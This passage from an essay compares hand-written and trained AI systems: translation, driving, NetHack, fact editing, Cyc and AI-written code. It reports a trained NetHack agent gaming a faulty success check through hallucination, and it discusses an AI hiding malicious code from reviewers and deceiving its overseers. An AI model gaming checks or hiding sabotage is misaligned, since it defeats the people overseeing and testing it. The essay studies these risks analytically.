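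InsideEVs reports that during the same demonstration the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led work on the software, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5 per cent of human drivers stop completely. The network had presumably learned the habit from them. In 2022, when US regulators objected to a feature that let the older software roll through some stop signs, Tesla could disable it with an update. To get the same result from a network, engineers have to change the clips it learns from or the way training scores its driving, then check that the car hasn't started to hesitate somewhere else. They can also return partly to the older approach by adding a hand-written rule that overrides the network at stop signs.

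The evidence that version 12 drove better is weaker than Google's evidence on translation. Teslarati describes early testers who reported smoother trips and never having to take over. A few trips provide little evidence about rare accidents, and Tesla published no controlled comparison of the two versions with the release note.

### The NetHack Challenge

Trained systems replaced older code in translation and driving, but hand-written programs beat trained ones in the game NetHack. The player explores a dungeon of about 50 levels to find an amulet and bring it back to the surface. The computer generates a new dungeon for each game, and a player whose character dies has to start again.

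The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge let people enter any kind of program to play the game NetHack. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that hand-written programs took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural network category. RAPH used a network only for fighting and relied on hand-written rules for eating, exploring and choosing between tasks. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, report a more than fourfold gap, possibly because they left out hybrids like RAPH.

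AutoAscend's rules for food are easy to read. The character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none, it eats stored rations when it gets hungry. If it is about to faint, it prays, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. In a fight, the program scores 34 actions and takes the one with the highest score. Thirty-two of these are moving, striking, throwing or firing something, and zapping a wand, each in any of eight directions. The other two are waiting and writing a word that scares off some monsters. Its developers could print these scores to find out why a character had charged at a monster instead of retreating, then raise or lower one.

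Knowing the rules was not enough to predict how a game would go. Some of the contest's programs kept weak characters on the top level, away from dangerous monsters. Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the large number of characters who starved, because a character who does not explore soon runs out of food. Staying out of danger and eating whatever is nearby are both sensible rules, but together they could cause a character to starve.

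Hambro and colleagues attribute the hand-written programs' success mainly to strategy. People who knew the game could write code for a plan such as finding a particular town, while a learning program had to discover such plans from rare rewards. But no entry came close to winning the game. Winning scores are at least 12,200 and average about 7 million.

Learned programs have improved since then. Piterbarg and colleagues recorded which strategy AutoAscend was using at each moment and trained networks on its games. Their best network beat earlier purely neural programs by 25 per cent when it could also practise, but they found that scaling up alone would not close the gap with AutoAscend. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, trained a program for 40 billion steps, and it reached several parts of the dungeon more consistently than any earlier program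 they knew of. They rewarded exploration instead of points and did not compare it with AutoAscend, so their results do not show whether learned programs have caught up. They also knew of no AI program that had ever beaten the game, but *LuckyMera* (2023) credits a hand-written program, BotHack, with winning an older version, mostly through a loophole that no longer works.

Some of the recent progress comes from combining the two approaches. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models play NetHack, either by choosing one basic action at a time or by calling on 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting. With the skills, the models got nearly three times as far on average, at 86 per cent less cost. The best model, GPT-5, reached the fourth level in 84 per cent of games with the skills and 3 per cent without them. It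 was still far from winning, though stronger models now exist.

The skills had gaps, as SYSTRAN's dictionary did. In one game, a guard in a vault wanted the character to drop its gold, and nobody had written a skill for that. GPT-5 tried several skills without success, then dropped the gold and left the vault using basic actions. A person could read all 78 skills and know what each was for, but could not predict from them that GPT-5 would escape this way.

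Another learned program exploited a mistake in hand-written code. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a program that researchers trained to reach a character called the Oracle. It learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen kept changing appearance at random. As soon as a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, the check for success counted the task as complete. The check did not account for hallucination, and earlier learning programs had never exposed the mistake. The researchers had not predicted the trained program's behavior, and they had also missed the fault in the check, even though its code was readable.

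### Correcting a single fact

Hand-written systems should have their clearest advantage when somebody needs to correct one fact. For example, Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022. In a knowledge base such as Cyc, a person can search for the outdated sentence, see who entered it and replace it. The system will then use "Astana" in any new conclusion it draws from that fact, though someone may have to recalculate older stored conclusions.

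The entry that caused an error is not always easy to find. Wheeler describes a coder puzzling over a translation in which a pilot was eating lunch as "the aircraft changed its bowl of flight". The French phrase was "assiette de vol", the aircraft's attitude, or angle in the air. The coder looked under "assiette" and found the correct translation. But "assiette" can also mean a dish, and a colleague had written an entry under "manger", to eat, that translated "assiette" as "bowl" whenever both words appeared in a sentence. To trace such entries, the staff first compiled a list of every entry that mentioned a given word, and later had SYSTRAN print the entries it had used.

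Once the coder had found the entry, deleting it would have corrected the sentence about the pilot but probably introduced errors into some sentences about meals. A better repair was to narrow the entry, for example so that it applied only when somebody was eating from the "assiette". The coder still had to imagine other sentences in which the two words might appear together.

In a trained network, no single weight holds the name of Kazakhstan's capital. Engineers can train the network further on the right answer, or use an editing method that calculates a small change to the weights. A simple version shows why side effects are hard to avoid. One layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers, k, by a table of weights, W, to get another list, v. Let k stand for a question about Kazakhstan's capital, v for "Nur-Sultan" and v* for "Astana". The smallest change to the table that gives the new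 answer is

new W = W + (v* − v)kᵀ/(k·k)

where k·k is the sum of the squares of the numbers in k. For a different question, whose list is j, the same change shifts the layer's output by

(v* − v) × (k·j)/(k·k)

If the two lists have no overlap, k·j is zero and the answer to the other question stays the same. If the fraction is 0.2, a fifth of the correction applies to the other question. A question about Uzbekistan's capital may well overlap with one about Kazakhstan's, which would wrongly move its answer towards "Astana". Practical methods use more elaborate calculations to protect other facts, but they have to estimate which facts need protecting.

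An edit can also fail to change facts that depend on it. The network may give the right name when asked for the capital but the old one when asked where the president works. A correction to a knowledge base spreads to whatever follows from it logically, while a correction to a network spreads to whatever the network represents in a similar way, which may include unrelated facts and leave out direct consequences.

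Editing methods have also proved less reliable than early tests suggested. In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues tried several of them on questions that language models had answered wrongly. The methods corrected 38.5 per cent of the errors, whereas earlier studies had reported success rates of around 96 per cent. Much of the difference arose because the earlier studies supplied the correct words of the answer one by one and asked the edited model only for the next word, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. When Yang's group edited the same model repeatedly, the methods failed badly within a thousand edits. By comparison, SYSTRAN's staff added about 100,000 entries for each language pair in eight years, and the translations improved.

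Developers can avoid some of this by keeping facts in documents outside the network and supplying them as input when it answers. Someone can then correct a document much as they would a knowledge base. This works well for names and prices, but the network's answers may still follow its training instead of the document, and nobody can write down everything it has learned about how people behave.

Size reduces some advantages of hand-written systems more than others. With a good trace, finding the entry behind one bad sentence takes about as long among 100,000 entries as among 6,000. Predicting what else an edit will affect takes longer with every entry that might apply to the same sentence, and by 1984 SYSTRAN's staff mostly ran new text through the program and looked for what had got worse. Engineers test a retrained network in much the same way, but SYSTRAN's staff could look up which entry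 had made a sentence worse.

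## How large a hand-built general AI would have been

SYSTRAN's staff wrote about 100,000 dictionary entries for each language pair, and translation is only one of the tasks a general AI would have to do. People who planned to build AGI by hand disagreed widely about how much they would have to write. Some expected to write a fairly small program that would learn or invent the rest, while others expected to enter millions of facts first.

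### A small program that improves itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a hand-built general AI to start as a small program. In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), he described a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite its own code. The first version could be much less intelligent than a person. It would make itself slightly better at programming, use that improvement to make a larger one, and continue until it was far more capable than anything its builders could have written.

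In his parable *Artificial Addition* (2007), Yudkowsky compared people who built knowledge bases by hand to engineers who don't know how addition works and try to build a calculator by entering sums one at a time, such as seven plus six is thirteen. Covering the numbers from 0 to 999 takes a million entries, and the calculator still can't add 1,000 and 1. Someone who understands carrying can write a few lines of code that work for every number.

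He thought a mind needed many specialised parts that worked together, and did not expect a single neat formula for intelligence. His seed would have been small compared with the finished AI, but perhaps not compared with R1. His institute hoped to prove that the program's goals would stay the same however much it rewrote itself, so that people could trust the finished AI without reading or understanding it.

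The extreme case of a compact design is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. The definition takes only a line or two of mathematics and includes no facts about the world. AIXI considers every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far. It gives a program n bits long the weight

2⁻ⁿ

so shorter explanations count for more, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

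Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's observations. One is 20 bits long and predicts that lever A pays one coin and lever B pays nothing. The other is 23 bits long and predicts that A pays nothing and B pays five coins. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. Lever A then has an expected payout of 8/9 × 1 = 0.89 coins and lever B has one of 1/9 × 5 = 0.56, so AIXI pulls A.

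Nobody can run AIXI on a real problem, because no procedure can tell in general which programs will ever finish. Hutter also defined a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of just 100 bits, roughly the length of twelve typed characters. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to make one decision. So a mathematician can understand AIXI's design completely without being able to say what it would do, except in tiny examples like the two levers.

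### Knowledge that somebody has to enter

Douglas Lenat thought that no program would get far without a great deal of knowledge. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a sentence in which someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Readers know that the head is the horse's, because barns don't have heads. If the sentence said "its roof" instead, they would know that the roof was the barn's. Cyc's staff would generalize the fact that horses have heads to all animals, then add that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal. All of these rules have exceptions, such as the occasional animal born with two heads.

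Lenat at first expected the work to be manageable. In 1985, he, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd set out a plan in *CYC* to encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, and then have a larger staff add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing the most similar existing entries. One of their examples was a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel. To understand it, a reader must already know that half a piece of coke is still coke, that people use fuel to store energy for later, and that nobody would bother to make coke from coal unless the coke was worth more.

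The three expected each new article to require dozens of new common-sense concepts at first, but after the first few thousand articles they expected to add only about one concept for every ten. Most articles were a paragraph long, and the three allowed a day for each paragraph, so they estimated that data entry would take about 150 person-years.

The estimates soon rose. In 1986 Lenat expected to need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. Another of his articles titled *CYC* reports that the staff had entered about a million assertions by 1995, when he thought the system was close to learning by reading. Years later, when Cyc had about 5 million assertions, he said it would need 100 million to reason like a person, according to an article by David Auerbach quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*. Cycorp took about 2,000 person-years to reach 30 million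 assertions, so at the same rate 100 million would have taken about 6,700 person-years.

Auerbach attributes much of the growth to exceptions. "Cats have four legs", for example, has to be qualified to allow for injured cats. The estimates also rose because nobody knew how much common sense there was. Lenat's team could count the articles in an encyclopedia, but not what its writers had left out because everybody knew it.

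### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, defended Lenat's view in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog they both wrote for. They mainly disagreed about whether a single project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world with its AI. The size of an AI mattered because a small team might discover a compact design and need nobody else's work. If an AI needed a vast stock of knowledge, progress would probably be slower, and projects would gain more from sharing what they had.

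Yudkowsky admired EURISKO, Lenat's program for discovering new heuristics, but thought that Lenat had since been wasting his life on Cyc. He thought EURISKO had lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson objected that Lenat had drawn a different lesson from EURISKO, namely that researchers overrated the design of AI systems and that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible. He expected any serious AI project to import Cyc's knowledge, since no other collection was nearly as large or as well connected.

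Yudkowsky replied by listing some of his earlier essays, including *Artificial Addition*. Hanson fairly answered that he doubted Lenat would disagree with them. Everyone would rather have the rule for carrying than a list of a million sums, but nobody knew of a similar rule that produces the fact that horses have one head. Hanson did not think Cyc was close to success either, because it seemed to contain so little of what people know.

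Hanson also wrongly expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned mostly from ordinary writing, and their developers did not need to import Cyc. Hanson and Lenat were right that a general system has to know an enormous amount, but people did not have to enter that knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky was right that a short program could acquire it, although the program's developers did not have the deep understanding of intelligence he had hoped for.

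### Why a short program does not stay readable

Steve Byrnes has argued that people could not have read an AGI's knowledge, whether programmers wrote it by hand or the system learned it. He asks whether the source code would include the fact that tyres are usually black. If it did, it would also need countless other facts and would become enormous. If it did not, the code would have to define a way of learning, and the fact would end up in whatever the system had learned.

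In such a design, people write the procedures for learning and for using what has been learned, and both can be perfectly clear. They also decide what form the stored knowledge takes. But the system fills the store itself, mostly with unlabeled parameters, which are internal quantities that nobody has given a meaning in human terms.

Today's language models hold very little of their knowledge in hand-written code. nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's program for training small language models, has about 600 lines in its two main files, though it relies on a large software library. It can train a model with 124 million weights. A competent programmer can read the 600 lines in an afternoon but will learn almost nothing from them about what the model knows.

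1a3orn's *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) is more optimistic but reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that neural networks are hard to interpret mainly because of the subjects they learn about, and that their structure is easier to study than that of any other known approach to general intelligence. Researchers have worked out exactly how some small networks do simple tasks, which they could hardly have done if networks were opaque by nature.

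One critic of Byrnes offered as a counterexample a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, by a roundabout method involving waves. A programmer can do the same in one line of Python, by adding the numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 12. Byrnes answered that this comparison was misleading because the one-line program has no unlabeled parameters, and any AGI would need some to do useful work in the real world.

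Byrnes offered what he thought was a more realistic comparison. Suppose one program recognises objects in photographs with a network of 100 million weights, and another does so with 5 million lines of Python that contain a million meaningless variable names. He agreed that the Python would be easier to understand, but not by much.

The critic replied that people can prove things about code more easily than about a network, and that software could rewrite the Python into a clearer form without changing what it does. The critic also guessed that an image-recognition program might need only a few hundred lines. Byrnes thought that was certainly too few, since people can easily recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object. He thought rewriting would help, but that the visual world is too complicated for a very simple program to capture. He also doubted that anyone could prove much that was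 important about what an AGI would do in the real world, because the real world would not be part of the proof.

The critic is right that code has an advantage here. A programmer could prove, without knowing what any variable stands for, that the 5 million lines never divide by zero. But to prove that the program recognises trees, somebody would first have to specify what a tree looks like, which was already the hard part of writing the program.

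In a review of Wentworth's post on labels, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Byrnes shows how the advantage of having fewer parameters depends on size. If a structured model needs 5 unlabeled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the structured model is easier to understand. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the ratio is still 1 to 1,000, but nobody can understand either. At one parameter per second without breaks, a person would need about 32,000 years to look at the trillion and 32 million years to look at the quadrillion.

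Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) adds a mathematical reason to expect complexity. It cites a 2006 proof by Shane Legg about programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such predictor, somebody can write a second program that runs a copy of it and always outputs the other digit. The predictor gets every digit of that sequence wrong, yet the second program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore be about that complex.

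The proof is about the worst case, and the world is not designed to defeat any particular program, so a short program might still learn a great deal about the world, as nanoGPT's 600 lines do about text. Wyeth also thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but expects it to learn and rewrite itself until it looks like noise. Wyeth is not sure that starting with a short program makes the result any safer.

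Some people accept that nobody could read a billion learned concepts, but think a better design might at least store them in a known format, so that engineers could say how the system forms and uses beliefs. Others would accept an unreadable model of the world if people could read the system's goals, which might be short. Readable goals would be a real improvement on current networks, but they would still have to refer to things in the world. If a goal mentions people, somebody has to find out which of the billion concepts stands for people and whether it covers everyone it should.

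### Thirty million assertions at ten seconds each

If people had written all the knowledge themselves, as Lenat planned, every assertion would at least have meant something to the person who entered it. Suppose that a specialist could read and understand each of Cyc's 30 million assertions in ten seconds. That is generous, since a specialist could easily spend minutes just choosing the right context for one. The reading would take

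30,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 83,000 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 42 years, or a whole career. By the end, the reader would have forgotten most of the early assertions, and other people would have changed many of them.

This reader would have looked at each assertion only by itself. If each one combined in some important way with ten others, there would be 150 million pairs to consider. Reading them at ten seconds a pair would take another 208 working years.

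A team of 1,000 specialists could do the reading much faster, finishing in about two weeks if each read 30,000 assertions. But if they divided the assertions at random, any two that interacted would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to the same reader. Dividing them by subject would work far better, because assertions about horses mostly combine with others about animals. Even then, some problems would come from combinations that cross subjects, as with Cyc's melted statue.

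Whether a team's understanding is good enough depends on the question. If the AI gives a wrong answer, its trace lists the assertions it used, and a few of the right specialists can meet and find the fault without knowing the other 29.9 million assertions. But someone might ask, before the AI goes into use, whether it would ever deceive the people in charge of it. The answer could depend on the combination of its goals, its beliefs about people, and how it makes plans. No specialist is responsible for that question, and 1,000 reports that each find nothing wrong in one subject would not answer it.

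Xuan was therefore right that a program can be understandable even if no single person understands all of it, at least when people need only to read it, trace it or make local changes. Predicting its behavior is harder to divide among several people, as it was with the epidemic simulator.

### Having an AI write the code

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon proposed in 2024 that AI could do the kind of writing that Lenat's staff had been unable to finish. In their plan, developers keep a powerful trained AI confined to a laboratory and have it build a second AI out of ordinary code. The trained AI proposes one small change at a time. Other AI systems and people review each change, and tests and simulations check its effects. Only the second AI leaves the laboratory, after people have removed any dangerous skills.

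For this second AI, they preferred many narrower programs that work together, such as one that washes dishes and another that walks the dog, because they considered a fully autonomous AGI too dangerous even if people could read it. But they also hoped the method might eventually replace the training of large networks altogether, and they roughly estimated how much code that would take.

They reasoned that a person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn only about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, the program would have 100 million lines, about as many as they attribute to Apple's macOS.

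The multiplication is correct, since 20 years contain about 10.5 million minutes, but that includes time spent asleep. With 16 waking hours a day, the total falls to 7 million. The rate of learning is also a guess, and others have guessed much lower. In 1991, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum reported several estimates of around a million concepts. One came from Marvin Minsky, who assumed four new concepts an hour for 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21. But 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, of which about 123,000 are waking, so his method gives about half a million concepts.

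Lenat thought that the number of concepts did not matter much, because it depends on how people write them down. Cyc needs no separate entry for liquid nitrogen because it can build the concept from "liquid form" and "nitrogen". His figures for 1995, a million assertions about 100,000 concepts, do come to ten per concept, but some concepts need far more than the average. SYSTRAN needed 550 entries just to translate "in" into French. Lenat and Marcus doubt that even ordinary language can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, so ten lines of code would hardly be enough for either.

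Even if the estimate is right, 100 million lines would be a lot to review. At ten seconds a line, close to the pace many guides recommend for careful code review, one person would need about 139 working years. A thousand reviewers could finish in about seven weeks, but they would have the same difficulty with faults that cross from one reviewer's part to another's. Segerie and Gédéon also admire SQLite, a widely used database program with about 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, the tests for their AI would run to 59 billion lines, too many for people to read.

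Their main evidence that the code might stay compact is the chess engine Stockfish. Before it used a neural network, Stockfish gained more than 700 Elo points while its code stayed about the same length. But Stockfish had a narrow task and a clear measure of success, and a general AI would have neither.

Segerie and Gédéon also ran a small experiment in recognising one kind of flower in photographs by combining parts that people could name. They trained one small network to detect petals and another to detect the disk at the centre, then combined these into a detector for whole flower heads, which was right about 85 per cent of the time. The full system correctly judged whether the flower was present in 76 per cent of a balanced set of photographs, where guessing would get 50 per cent. An ordinary network with the same number of layers got 92 per cent.

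So their system made three times as many mistakes on one category, and its smallest parts were still trained networks. A person could check whether it had missed the petals or the disk, which the ordinary network didn't allow, but couldn't find out why the petal detector had missed a petal. They also had a language model draw a diagram of how the parts of various objects fit together, and the diagram grew steadily as the model saw more images. They worried that it could become unmanageable, and hoped that the model could periodically clean it up. The experiment gives little support to an estimate of ten lines for each concept, though it was a quick first attempt and its poor score does not show that the method must fail.

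A reader of the proposal raised a different problem, that an AI could hide malicious behaviour in the code it writes. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write code that looks innocent but does something malicious, and in the best entries the malicious part could pass for an honest mistake. To catch an AI doing this, reviewers would have to catch nearly every bug. The reader suggested a strict style that bans the constructs in which such tricks are easiest to hide, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory does in its rules for C programs. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that they assume the AI writing the code will not deceive anyone this skilfully.

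### How well people understand code that AI writes

Programmers now review AI-written code every day, which gives some evidence of how well they understand it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 66 per cent complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 45 per cent said that debugging AI-written code took more time. Only about 16 per cent said it was hard to understand how or why the code worked. These answers are developers' opinions of their own understanding, mostly of fairly short pieces of code, but they suggest that people can usually read what an AI has written and have more trouble noticing where it is slightly wrong.

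Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested understanding directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers, to write short programs with a Python library they had not used before, some with an AI assistant and some without. Everyone then took a quiz on the library and the code. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most.

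Participants' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who repeatedly relied on it to debug their code did worst, and those who had it write their code also scored poorly. Those who asked it to explain things did much better. Reviewers of a plain-code AI would be paid to ask for explanations, so they might do better than the average participant. But they would have to learn far more than the one short program each participant had just finished working on.

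People who already know a program well are better placed to judge changes to it. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced developers as they worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for years. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, which fits Naur's view that only people with a theory of a program can tell which changes suit it. They thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the difference in speed is out of date, but the study is still a reason not to rely on programmers' impressions of how well their work with AI is going.

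Better models write more reliable code, but they also write it faster than people can read it. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 44 hours to read the 16,000-line collection of programs that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt without help. If agents can write more in an hour than human teams used to write in months, a reviewer who starts without understanding the program will never catch up. Segerie and Gédéon propose having other AI systems do much of the reviewing. Anthropic's model found old bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, which suggests that such systems can read code very well. People would then have good reason to think the code had few ordinary bugs, but most of what they knew about how it worked would come from an AI.
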